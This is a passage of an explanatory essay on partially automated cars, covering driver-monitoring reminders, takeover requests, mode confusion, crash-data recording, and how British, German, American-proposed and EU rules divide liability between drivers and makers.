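Designers can also leave small tasks to the driver. In *Development of a Modular Tool for Safety Assessments of Human-Machine-Interaction*, Wiggerich gives the example of a BMW system that at first left drivers to slow down for roundabouts but later did it for them. Drivers who brake for themselves feel the car slowing and judge the gap in traffic as part of the same action. Drivers who only watch have to judge the gap separately, with less information. Automating an easy part of a task can therefore make the rest more difficult. Wiggerich draws this argument from earlier research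 rather than from a test.

### Monitoring and attention reminders

Most partly automated cars monitor their drivers with either a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel or a camera that tracks the eyes or head. If the driver seems inattentive, the car issues increasingly insistent reminders.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people adapt to these reminders. They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 drivers who had never used partial automation, and filmed them for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. At the time, Autopilot relied only on the steering wheel sensor. The first reminder was a silent message with a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, a tone followed, then two tones, and finally a continuous tone while the car slowed and locked the driver out of Autopilot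 for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stayed at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts (total) | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond before the tones began, but they also took their hands off the wheel more between reminders. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share spent on phone use, eating and other unrelated activities was nine points higher. By week 4, drivers who let go of the wheel after a reminder did so about a second sooner. Some drivers used a knee instead of their hands to satisfy the sensor.

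IIHS president David Harkey said in IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* that people who learn that attention means nudging the wheel will do that. A companion study also linked partial automation to more distraction in all three groups of Volvo drivers it examined, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

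These results don't show that reminders made the drivers less attentive, because nobody drove without reminders for comparison. Without them, growing trust in the car might have led to even worse habits. The fall in lockouts is also less impressive than it looks, because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16.

The reminders had side effects. While the silent message was on, drivers spent 56% of the time looking at the road, down from 77% just before, because many looked at the screen. In about half of the first-stage cases that the researchers could check, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder came. Drivers can nudge the wheel to prove this, but one Tesla user quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to do so without accidentally switching Autopilot off, which can leave nobody steering the car.

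A driver-facing camera removes the need to nudge the steering wheel and can distinguish a driver who is reading from one who is looking ahead, but it can't detect what the driver expects the car to do.

### Rating the safeguards

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, use several kinds of escalating alert, involve the driver in automatic lane changes and stay off when the seat belt is unfastened, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). Of the first 14 systems, none was rated good, one was acceptable (Teammate in the Lexus LS), two were marginal and 11 were poor, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024).

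Carmakers have limited reason to respond. *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (IIHS, 2026) lists the criteria for the institute's main award, which cover crash tests, headlights and frontal crash prevention, but not these safeguards. The Tesla Model Y won the award that September. Kidd points out that IIHS, unlike the federal regulator, can't compel carmakers to make changes.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, introduced grades for assisted driving in 2020. The grades depend on the balance between how much help the car gives and how well it keeps the driver engaged, so a capable system loses marks if it lets the driver's attention lapse. Wiggerich worked with experts from Euro NCAP's test laboratories to develop a checklist covering the manual, the displays and driver monitoring, but argues that assessors should also test how real users understand and use a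 system. The Tesla study supports this recommendation, since it found that drivers can comply with every reminder and still spend more time on their phones.

Safeguards also have to stay on. Tesla answered an Autopilot recall with a software update that added warnings. CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that the regulator later found that some of these warnings were optional and that drivers could reverse them.

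### Warnings and displays of intent

Timely takeover requests have the best evidence of improving drivers' ability to intervene. On the Chalmers track, none of the 33 drivers who received a timely request hit the object. However, it is difficult to make a car warn of an error that its software hasn't detected.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of malfunctions in bends, concludes that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to spot the error themselves. It recommends that the car warn drivers of a possible malfunction before the bend, at least 1.74 seconds ahead, which is the upper limit it found for their steering reactions. That minimum looks too short, as 86% of accident analysts in the accompanying survey thought drivers would need extra time to respond to a warning because they must first understand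 it.

A car can warn of a bend that its map shows to be difficult, even if it can't predict that it will fail there. It can also display its planned path. At the roadworks, the software did not detect that the old markings were wrong, but such a display would have shown a line running into the barrier, and a driver who saw it early could have acted before the car turned. The drawback is that the driver has to look at the display, unless the designer projects the path onto the windscreen or conveys it through the steering wheel.

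George and colleagues recommend displays of intent in one of their three guidelines:

- make it effortless for the driver to intervene
- communicate what the automation intends through touch, sight and sound
- allocate authority clearly, so that the driver is appropriately engaged.

Their data support the first guideline best. Participants said that easy overriding gave them a sense of control, and under shared control they reacted sooner and used less force. But the two modes differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show that less effort caused the faster reactions. Some participants also said the wheel's gentle forces helped them understand the car, which supports the second guideline. The experiment didn't test a visual or audible display.

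The third guideline fits the results least well. Traded control divides authority more clearly, yet drivers did better when they shared the steering. Clear authority may still matter on a longer drive or in a car with several modes, but this experiment doesn't show it.

Designing a car to feel cooperative also carries a risk. Participants felt that the car understood them better when they had to fight the wheel less, although it followed a fixed path and did not adapt to them. George and colleagues recognise that careful tuning might produce this feeling without real understanding. On the Chalmers track, every driver who crashed had trusted the car to handle the object, so a car that merely feels cooperative could make its driver slower to intervene.

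### Showing which mode is active

A driver who misreads the mode may have the time and skill to act but not know that they need to. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, describe further errors from the road tests near Gothenburg, where drivers had confused Level 2 with Level 3. Three drivers accidentally switched Level 2 off by pressing a pedal, six times in all. They noticed only after a while and didn't understand why it had happened. Others were unsure what the car was doing after they took over from Level 3. It had returned to manual driving, but two of them had expected Level 2, which they had been using before.

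An extra sound may not solve this. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier road study in which drivers missed an accidental deactivation even though the car signalled it visually and audibly. They recommend that a car always change modes according to the same logic, so that drivers can learn what to expect. Leaving out a mode might help more. In another study they cite, drivers who alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 made more mode errors than drivers who had only Level 2. The German makers that retreated from Level 3 have removed that mode, though for other reasons.

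### Training and licensing

Training can correct a driver's false beliefs about the system, and Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones. It is less clear whether training keeps drivers attentive. The drivers in the Tesla study had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and another hour on the road, far more than most buyers get, but four of the 14 ignored the reminders long enough to be locked out.

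Driving tests could check whether people can manage an automated car. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues asked eight professional assessors from the Dutch licensing authority to think aloud while trying a simulated Level 3 system in real traffic jams. Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road, while a hidden driver in front drove the car. The assessors received 88 takeover requests and took over another 43 times without being asked, for example when the car left a large gap in front.

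The assessors kept checking mirrors and neighbouring lanes even though Level 3 would let them look away. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that a test should cover anticipation and smooth transitions as well as reactions to a takeover request. That seems sensible for Level 2, but it is a questionable standard for Level 3, because the researchers had told the assessors to monitor the system, and the assessors were experts who knew that colleagues would study their remarks. An ordinary driver could pass such a test and still lose concentration later that day. If licensing authorities required Level 3 drivers to keep watching, drivers would lose the relief that Level 3 offers and have to go back to monitoring, which people do badly.

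### Changing who does what during a drive

A driver and car can divide the work differently at different times. In 2021 Leila Methnani and colleagues proposed *variable autonomy*, in which a system's level of independence can change while it runs, as a way to achieve meaningful human control. They argued that a human's presence alone doesn't amount to oversight. Variable autonomy can make blame fairer only if each change of level also settles who is responsible from then on.

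*Adaptive automation* distinguishes two ways of responding to a distracted driver. With *forced manual driving*, the car drives until the driver stops paying attention, then makes them take over. Tesla's lockout works roughly like this. It punishes inattention, but gives control to someone who has just shown they aren't watching. With *backup automation*, the person drives and the car steps in when they are distracted.

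Backup automation suits people better, because driving keeps them attentive. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* gives some indirect support, reporting that front crash prevention reduces front-to-rear collisions by 50%. But emergency braking acts only for a moment, whereas a backup that steers whenever the driver glances away might lead drivers to glance away more. It would also sometimes intervene wrongly, though observers in the blame experiments readily blamed a machine for that.

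An explicit handover needs at least a request, an acknowledgement and a clear moment when the duty passes to the driver. The moment the driver presses the button is probably too early, because drivers in the Chalmers road tests needed several more seconds to regain their normal attention to the road. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues note in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* that drivers also need a while to stabilise the car after an abrupt handover. A car could keep helping with the steering and emergency braking during those seconds. The maker would then have to accept some responsibility for that period, since the driver has agreed to drive but may not yet be ready.

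### What an event recorder must store

After a crash, investigators need to know who was controlling the car and what each party could have done. A recorder that can answer this has to store more than whether the automation was on:

| What to store | What it helps investigators establish |
|---|---|
| The active mode, and each change with its cause | Whether the driver, the car or nobody was steering |
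| What the software detected and planned | Whether it failed silently, and when |
| Each warning or request, and its form | How long the driver had to respond |
| Gaze, and hands on the wheel | Whether the driver could have noticed the hazard |
| Steering, braking and accelerator inputs from both driver and car | Who caused each movement |
| A shared clock for all of these | What happened first |

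The Katy crash shows why inputs matter. "Autopilot on" and "accelerator fully pressed" lead to opposite conclusions, and the order of the two events also matters, so the clock has to be precise. Mueller and colleagues synchronised their video and vehicle data 30 times a second, which at 110 km/h gives about one reading per metre. A record with one reading per second could miss a late swerve entirely.

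Driver state is the hardest item to capture. In the Tesla study, darkness, sunglasses and other problems left about a third of first-stage reminders without usable data on where the driver was looking. A missing reading shouldn't count as inattention. Continuous filming also intrudes on people's privacy, which is a reason to overwrite the footage quickly unless there is a crash.

A warning gives investigators a convenient point from which to measure a driver's reaction. If the system fails without one, they have to work out when an attentive driver would have seen the problem, which requires footage of the road and a record of what the software detected. A recorder that stores only warnings and driver inputs will capture the driver's delay to the tenth of a second but omit the software's error. The dispute over Tesla's data in the Key Largo case is a reason to keep a copy of the data that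 the driver and investigators can read without the manufacturer's help.

### Reminders that add responsibility without ability

George and colleagues think drivers need reminders of accountability to understand their role. But a driver who takes such a reminder seriously can still be unable to act on it.

On the Chalmers track, Victor and colleagues found that reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel but did not prevent the crashes. If one of those drivers had crashed on a public road, the maker could show that it had explained the system's limits and that the driver had complied with the car's reminders. This evidence would show that someone can do what the car asks and still crash, but it would also look like proof that the driver had every chance to avoid the crash. The driver, having felt responsible throughout, may not think to point out that complying with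 the reminders was not enough to prevent it.

The case for reminders is still strong. In the Tesla study, drivers had both hands off the wheel for 48% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 35% just after it, and escalated reminders became much rarer over the month. Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating alerts change behaviour immediately and over the longer term. Many of the Autopilot crashes in NHTSA's investigation involved hazards that an attentive driver could have seen for five seconds or more. A reminder that made an inattentive driver look up would have given them a real chance to brake, so removing reminders to protect drivers from unfair blame would be a mistake.

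How far a reminder supports blaming the driver depends on its wording and timing. "Look at the road", shown four seconds before the car reaches a visible barrier, gives the driver a chance to avoid it. If the message was "Apply slight turning force to steering wheel" and came two minutes earlier, the driver had no warning of the barrier and gained no time by obeying.

Reminder logs are also evidence about the manufacturer's conduct. One participant in the Tesla study was locked out of Autopilot 12 times in a month. A company that receives such data from its cars can identify drivers who are not supervising and see how common they are. If it keeps relying on them to catch its software's errors, the logs are evidence that the company, like the drivers, ignored warnings.

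## Legal rules for dividing responsibility between operators and makers

Whether those logs count against the company in court depends on what the law requires of it. The law usually treats the person at the wheel of a partly automated car as just its driver, and anyone who wants to hold the maker responsible has to show that the car was defective. A legislature can shift responsibility from drivers to makers by excusing drivers from some of their duties or by giving makers more.

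### Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* excuses the driver only in cars that drive themselves. It calls the person in the driving seat of such a car the *user-in-charge* while the self-driving feature is on. If the car speeds or runs a red light during that time, the user-in-charge commits no driving offence.

In other respects the Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver. According to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the British government's December 2025 call for evidence, users must hold a licence, stay awake and sober, and remain in the driving seat. They don't have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, which turns off when they need to take over driving, but using a mobile phone remains illegal. They are still responsible for unpaid tolls and for leaving the car where it isn't allowed. They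 lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to use the self-driving feature where the government has not authorised it.

The Act calls a takeover request a *transition demand*. It starts a *transition period*, which must be long enough for the user to get ready and take control, and the car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends. After that, users are responsible for the driving even if they never took control. But the car must also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. If it instead drives on into a queue of traffic, the user stays immune from any offence that results.

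Users who respond early also have some protection. Suppose a user looks up from a film, takes the wheel at once and hits a van half a second later. Although the user was driving at the moment of the crash, they keep the immunity if the crash resulted from what the car did earlier and they drove as well as a careful and competent driver would have in that situation. A court applying this rule has to ask what a driver could have done in half a second, a question that participants in the blame experiments tended to skip.

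Proving all this may be difficult. Defendants who rely on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out. Those who argue that the car failed to cope with an unresponsive user need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove their claim beyond reasonable doubt. In both cases, the best evidence is in the car's records. A user who was watching a film can't describe the road, and after cases like the crash in Katy, where the driver wrongly blamed Autopilot, a court has reason to distrust an unsupported claim that the car was driving. An innocent user whose data is missing could therefore lose the immunity.

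The immunity concerns criminal offences, but an earlier British law from 2018 deals with compensation. If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims, who don't have to prove a software defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. The person in the driving seat may be able to claim too, although a court can reduce the payment if they contributed to the crash, for example by not installing a software update.

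None of this would help the driver at the roadworks. Under the 2024 Act, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A Level 2 driver has to do that monitoring, so a Level 2 car can't qualify.

British drivers can't use the immunity yet either. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a late July summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that much of the Act still depends on further regulations. The part on automated taxi and bus services took effect in the spring. The government was consulting until September on draft safety principles, which would require self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. According to TransportXtra, the government planned another consultation for the second half of 2026 and aimed to have the regulations in place from the second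 half of 2027.

### When a German driver may look away

Since 2017, Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act has let drivers turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls while a highly automated system (roughly Level 3) is driving. They must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the system prompts them. They must also take over unprompted if it should be obvious from the circumstances that the system can no longer be used as intended.

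A British user-in-charge has no such duty to act on obvious circumstances. Someone who looks up from a film, sees the car heading for a closed lane and goes back to watching would commit no driving offence, because the Act's exceptions don't cover ignoring a danger that the car has not reported. A German driver who did the same would probably be at fault. The German rule protects the roadworker better, and a driver who has already noticed the danger is able to act on it.

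It is hard to decide what was obvious. A court judges after the crash, when heavy rain or a strange noise that meant little to someone reading a book may look like a clear warning. Participants in the blame experiments held even absent owners of driverless cars responsible because they thought the owners should have foreseen trouble. Courts could limit the risk of judging by hindsight by asking what someone lawfully reading would have noticed, since asking what someone watching the road would have seen takes away the permission to look away.

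German law also sets no fixed number of seconds for the driver to respond. The standard is "without undue delay", so a court can allow more time to a driver who has to understand a complicated junction than to one who only has to brake in a straight line. As a result, drivers can't know in advance how quickly they have to be ready.

### Widen and Koopman's rules for the awkward middle

American drivers have even less certainty. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer, write in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) that a maker can design a car so that its driver may watch a film, but an owner's manual doesn't determine criminal law, so a court could still hold the driver responsible for a crash that happened while the system was on. Koopman told a congressional committee about a company that was promising customers they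 could play video games on the dashboard but would not commit to taking responsibility for a crash while they played (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023).

Widen and Koopman propose treating the software as a *computer driver* with the same *duty of care* as a human driver, to take reasonable care not to harm others. The maker would be liable if the computer driver breached that duty. Koopman (2023) explains in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that the standard is a reasonable driver, not an average one. As with a human driver, a victim of a car that ran a red light would only have to show that it ran the light, and would not need experts to find the fault in the code.

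For most vehicles it is easy to decide who has this duty. A person who steers has it in an ordinary car, and the maker has it in a robotaxi. The awkward middle is what Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, call *supervisory* mode, where a computer drives and a person has to help keep it safe. Their rules for this mode are:

- While the computer is steering, the computer driver has the duty of care.
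- The computer can hand the duty back by asking the human to take over. The duty also returns if the human ignores warnings from the driver monitoring system.
- In both cases the human has ten seconds to regain control before the duty passes.
- A person must intervene when it is reasonable to expect that they would know they need to.

Koopman set out the ten-second rule, which he called a "safe harbor", in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*. Koopman and Widen (2023), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, add that for part of the handover the human cannot have *contributory negligence* as a matter of law. Contributory negligence is fault by an injured person that can reduce or rule out their compensation, so a maker could not argue during that time that an injured driver should have reacted faster.

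In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 95 km/h on a motorway while its driver lawfully watches a film. A broken-down van blocks the lane. The car asks the driver to take over and hits the van four seconds later, just as the driver's hands reach the wheel. The car covers about 106 metres in those four seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the average takeover time above Level 2 was 2.80 seconds. In that time the car would travel 74 metres, and firm braking would take another 50, so an average driver could not have stopped before reaching the van.

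Only four of the ten seconds had passed, so under Widen and Koopman's rules the computer driver still had the duty of care. A court would ask whether a reasonable human driver would have hit the van. If the van was visible from 300 metres away, a reasonable person would have braked, so the maker has to pay. If the van had swerved into the lane at the last moment, a careful human might have hit it too, and then neither the driver nor the maker was negligent.

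The result changes if the driver keeps watching the film and the car hits the van twelve seconds after the request. The duty has then passed to the driver, who had time to respond. The British Act could still protect this driver if the crash resulted from the car's failure to cope with someone who didn't take over. That seems the better rule when a car drives on at full speed, because the maker can plan for drivers who have fallen asleep or become ill. But it also protects a driver who ignored the request, so a legislature that adopts it may want a separate, smaller penalty for ignoring requests.

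| Situation | British Act | German law | Widen and Koopman's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash 4 seconds after a takeover request | Driver immune if the transition period is still running | Depends on whether the driver delayed unduly | Maker has the duty of care |
| Crash 12 seconds after the request, with a ten-second period and no response | Driver answers, unless the car failed to cope safely | Driver probably at fault | Driver has the duty of care |
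| Silent failure at Level 2 | No immunity | Driver had no right to look away | Maker has the duty of care, but the driver must intervene if they should know to |

The proposal is the only one of the three that would change much for the driver at the roadworks. The computer was steering and gave no warning, so the duty of care stayed with it. A human who followed old markings into a barrier would be negligent, so the maker would be responsible for the crash. The driver might share the fault, because roadworks signs are a reason to take over, but would no longer be the only one with a duty to avoid the barrier.

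Ten seconds is a compromise, since drivers in the Chalmers road tests needed fifteen to regain their normal attention to the road. Widen and Koopman themselves ask in JURIST whether a car might leave its driver in a situation no reasonable person could recover from in ten seconds. A fixed period is still useful because drivers can learn it, and because it stops a maker from escaping responsibility by handing over control a tenth of a second before impact. The rule would be fairer if the ten seconds were a minimum, with more time for a driver who shows that the situation required it.

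The UN's rules for automated lane keeping also use a ten-second period, but this may change. The British Act leaves the period to later regulations. According to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a draft UN regulation for automated driving systems sets no minimum and leaves makers to justify the period they choose. If the driver becomes liable when the period ends, a maker that chooses a shorter period is responsible for less time. Regulators would need to test the maker's justification against how ordinary drivers perform.

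### Europe's new rules for claims against makers

Koopman told Congress that product liability should be a last resort, because victims of an ordinary traffic offence shouldn't have to prove that a product was defective. The European Union still relies mainly on product liability, but has made defects easier to prove. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

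The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes with the car or in a later update. After the sale, a maker stays responsible for defects its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates the car needs to stay safe. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product as well as how the manual tells them to. A maker that knows drivers' minds wander can therefore expect a court to take that into account.

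Injured people also get help with evidence. Once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this is likely. The maker may then try to rebut the presumption. In the Key Largo case, Tesla wrongly told the plaintiffs that its crash data did not exist. A company that made the same claim to a European court would risk losing the argument about the defect.

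Under the most useful provision for operators, a maker's liability to the victim isn't reduced when a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury. If the car at the roadworks injured a worker, and a court found that the software was defective and that the driver should have looked up, the maker couldn't reduce the worker's compensation by blaming the driver. In Florida, by contrast, the jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault, and Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages. Under the European rule, a company found liable for the same crash would have owed the bystanders all the compensatory damages, but not the American punitive damages.

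This removes one financial reason to blame drivers, but others remain. National law may let the maker recover part of the money from the driver. If the driver is the one injured, a court can reduce their compensation for their own fault, so the maker still gains by arguing that the driver wasn't paying attention. The directive also covers only compensation, so it would be no defence for a driver facing prosecution. The older rules still apply to cars that were already on the market, which will be most cars on the road for years.

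Courts will still have to decide which failures make a partly automated car defective. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman suggests separating limitations from misbehaviour. A limitation is a clear boundary that drivers understand and can comfortably manage, such as a car that never responds to traffic lights. Misbehaviour is something an ordinary supervisor can't be expected to correct, such as a sudden swerve, and Koopman would treat it as a design defect. He also suggests that the car enforce limits that are a matter of degree, because drivers can't tell exactly how worn a road marking must be before a camera can't detect it.

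On this view, a maker could not defend itself in the roadworks case merely by printing "may not detect all lane markings" in the manual, because drivers can't act on a warning that doesn't tell them when to expect trouble. If the car can recognise roadworks signs, it could warn the driver or switch off in time, and a court could reasonably ask why it didn't. If no available technology could have recognised the signs, the case for calling the car defective is weaker, though the maker may still have been wrong to offer the feature on roads where roadworks are common.

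### Rules for monitoring, records and product names

A claim against a maker can only follow a crash, but technical regulations apply beforehand. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, requires visible and audible warnings and at least ten seconds for the driver to respond. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a *minimal risk manoeuvre* and bring itself to a safe stop. The regulation therefore limits how much depends on the driver.

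UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems and leaves the driver responsible throughout. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate its warnings if the driver is not. This gives makers some responsibility for the driver's attention, but a driver can pass the car's checks and still fail to respond, as happened on the Chalmers test track.

When a maker attributes a crash to driver inattention, Koopman would ask whether the monitoring system noticed it. If it didn't, he counts this as a shortcoming of the system that contributed to the crash. If it did, he would ask whether the car then reduced the risk, first by driving more cautiously and eventually by stopping. A regulator could ask the same questions when approving a car, before anyone is hurt. The questions are less useful when a driver watches the road but expects the car to brake, because a camera would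 detect no inattention.

Rules on data matter just as much to a driver who has to prove who was in control. Regulation 157 already requires a recorder, and guidelines for a wider UN regulation build on it. According to the British call for evidence, cars are expected to record when the automation starts and stops, when a human brakes, accelerates or steers while it is on, and when the car begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. After a collision, the car would also keep sensor data and the software's commands to the brakes and steering.

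Such a record would have settled the dispute in Katy quickly, and it would help a British user-in-charge claim the immunity. But the expected list doesn't include where the driver was looking, and these rules cover only self-driving systems. Drivers who may look away need gaze records less than drivers who must supervise the system. At Level 2, where the parties usually dispute whether the driver was paying attention, a driver may have to rely on whatever data the maker chose to store.

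Lawmakers can also restrict marketing that gives drivers false beliefs about what a car can do. From 7 January 2027, companies marketing to British consumers may not call a car "self-driving", "autonomous", "driverless" or "automated" unless the government has recognised it as able to drive itself. Simmons & Simmons note that "autonomous emergency braking" remains acceptable because it describes a single feature. A separate offence in the 2024 Act covers marketing that is likely to mislead buyers about whether a car can drive itself, even if it uses none of the banned words.

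Other authorities have acted against particular names for driver-assistance systems. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving was misleading, and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars. Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping the name Autopilot from its marketing in the state. China's industry ministry told carmakers in April 2025 to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 cars that included driver monitoring.

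Tesla has also renamed Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) links the new name and a revised Regulation 171 to the company's attempt to win approval in the EU and Britain.

An accurate name helps drivers who would otherwise think the car needs no supervision, but it helps much less once drivers have learned to trust the car by using it. Koopman gives the example of a car that stops at 999 stop signs in a row. Hardly anyone will be ready to brake when it fails to stop at the thousandth, whatever the feature is called. An accurate name also weakens one of the driver's defences. The family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez could argue that Tesla had misled him partly through its product's name, but the owner of a car with "Assisted Driving" will find that harder to argue. That is fair if the driver understood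 the system's limits, but it would be unfair to treat the name as proof that the driver could compensate for them.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Duties to supervise automated systems are spreading to hospitals and offices. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some medical devices and software for choosing job applicants. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying too readily on the output, disregard it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

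These requirements largely follow Flemisch's rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. A manager who has to approve an algorithm's choice of job applicants without seeing the applications lacks the ability and support to oversee it. If the algorithm discriminates, the manager can point out that the employer had a duty to provide both. Without the Act, the manager might have little defence except that the software recommended those applicants.

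The same duties could expose an overseer to blame. Employers have to assign the job to someone, and that person will be easy to identify after a mistake. An employer could produce a training certificate and a record showing that the overseer was free to reject every recommendation. If the overseer had 40 seconds for each decision, the certificate would show that they knew the danger of relying on the software, but not that they had no time to do anything else. The experiment about the nurse and the hospital's AI system suggested that people may still blame an overseer even when the employer has also failed.

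The Act's effect on overseers will depend on how strictly regulators interpret competence and support. If employers can comply by giving overseers an afternoon of training, the Act will mostly create a person to blame. It will protect overseers better if employers also have to show that each person has time to examine cases, can disagree without being punished, and does sometimes change the outcome. Article 14 contains one specific requirement of this sort, for certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with limited exceptions. Uber, by contrast, removed the second person from its test cars.

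The main oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duties mostly don't cover cars, because the EU regulates those through its vehicle approval rules. A European driver therefore can't rely on Article 14 to argue that a carmaker asked for supervision nobody could provide.

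### Objections to protecting operators

The deterrence argument against immunity is that people will take less care if they can't be punished. It has little force against the British Act, which doesn't require users-in-charge to watch the road, so immunity can't weaken a duty to watch. Users who drink, fall asleep or ignore a transition demand can still be punished. The argument is stronger where a user notices a danger and does nothing. A narrow version of the German duty would answer it by requiring users to act on dangers they had seen, but not on those they might have seen if they had been watching.

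Widen and Koopman's proposal is more exposed to this objection because it also covers drivers who are supposed to be watching. A Level 2 driver who is reading messages and ignores the car's warnings would have ten seconds before the duty of care passed back to them, and a car at 110 km/h travels about 306 metres in that time. But the maker's system has just detected the inattention and can use those seconds to slow the car down. The driver also has to intervene in any danger they should know about, and can still be fined for using a phone. A rule about who pays for a crash is unlikely to be the reason someone reads messages at the wheel.

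Another objection concerns cost. Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, expect the allocation of liability to affect the price and adoption of automated vehicles as well as road safety. Makers set prices with liability in mind, but most of the cost exists whoever pays it. Suppose the failures of one system cause €20 million of damage a year across 100,000 cars. Each owner has to pay about €200 a year either way, to the maker if the maker is liable or to an insurer if the drivers are. One advantage of making the maker liable is that it can reduce the damage by improving the software. But maker liability can still add to the total cost if it leads to long lawsuits, or if makers charge extra because they can't predict what juries will award.

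Making the maker liable could also delay a system that would save lives. Suppose software causes 40 crashes where human drivers would have caused 100. The roads are safer, but the maker now pays for 40 crashes instead of almost none, and it might reasonably decide not to sell the software. It could charge more for the car, since its customers' insurers no longer have to pay for the 100 crashes, but insurance prices may take years to adjust, and a small company may not survive that long. This is a good reason to require insurance that spreads the cost, as Britain does, but not to charge the driver. The objection also depends on the software being safer. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that there was no independently vetted evidence that automated driving features improve safety, and insurance data on partial automation still show little benefit.

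Makers may prefer clear liability to uncertainty. Widen and Koopman point out that a Level 3 car should be hard to sell if its owner could face criminal charges for whatever the car does. However, BMW and Mercedes left their Level 3 systems out of new models despite Germany's 2017 law, although the systems' high price and low top speed would have hurt sales under any rules.

The most serious weakness of the immunities is that they leave out the drivers who most need protection, as the carmakers' move to Level 2+ illustrates. A company that sells a Level 3 car in Britain will have to ensure that the car can drive safely by itself and cope with a user who doesn't respond. If it sells nearly the same technology as Level 2+ and tells the customer to supervise, the customer remains the driver and is responsible for driving offences. Koopman describes a similar problem in America as the "Level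 2 Loophole". Many state laws regulate automation only from Level 3 upwards, and the level depends on the role the maker gives the human. A company can therefore avoid those laws by keeping a human supervisor and holding that person responsible for safety.

Level 2 drivers should not have full immunity, because their cars can't yet drive safely without someone watching. Widen and Koopman avoid this problem by placing the duty of care on whoever is steering, so a maker gains nothing by calling its system Level 2. A more modest reform would give supervising drivers the protection that British law gives users who have just taken over from the car. A supervising driver would be guilty of a driving offence only if a careful and competent person who had supervised the same car for as long could have prevented the crash. The rule wouldn't protect drivers who picked up a phone, but one who had watched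 the road for an hour and turned the wheel a second too late could ask the court to consider how other attentive supervisors perform.
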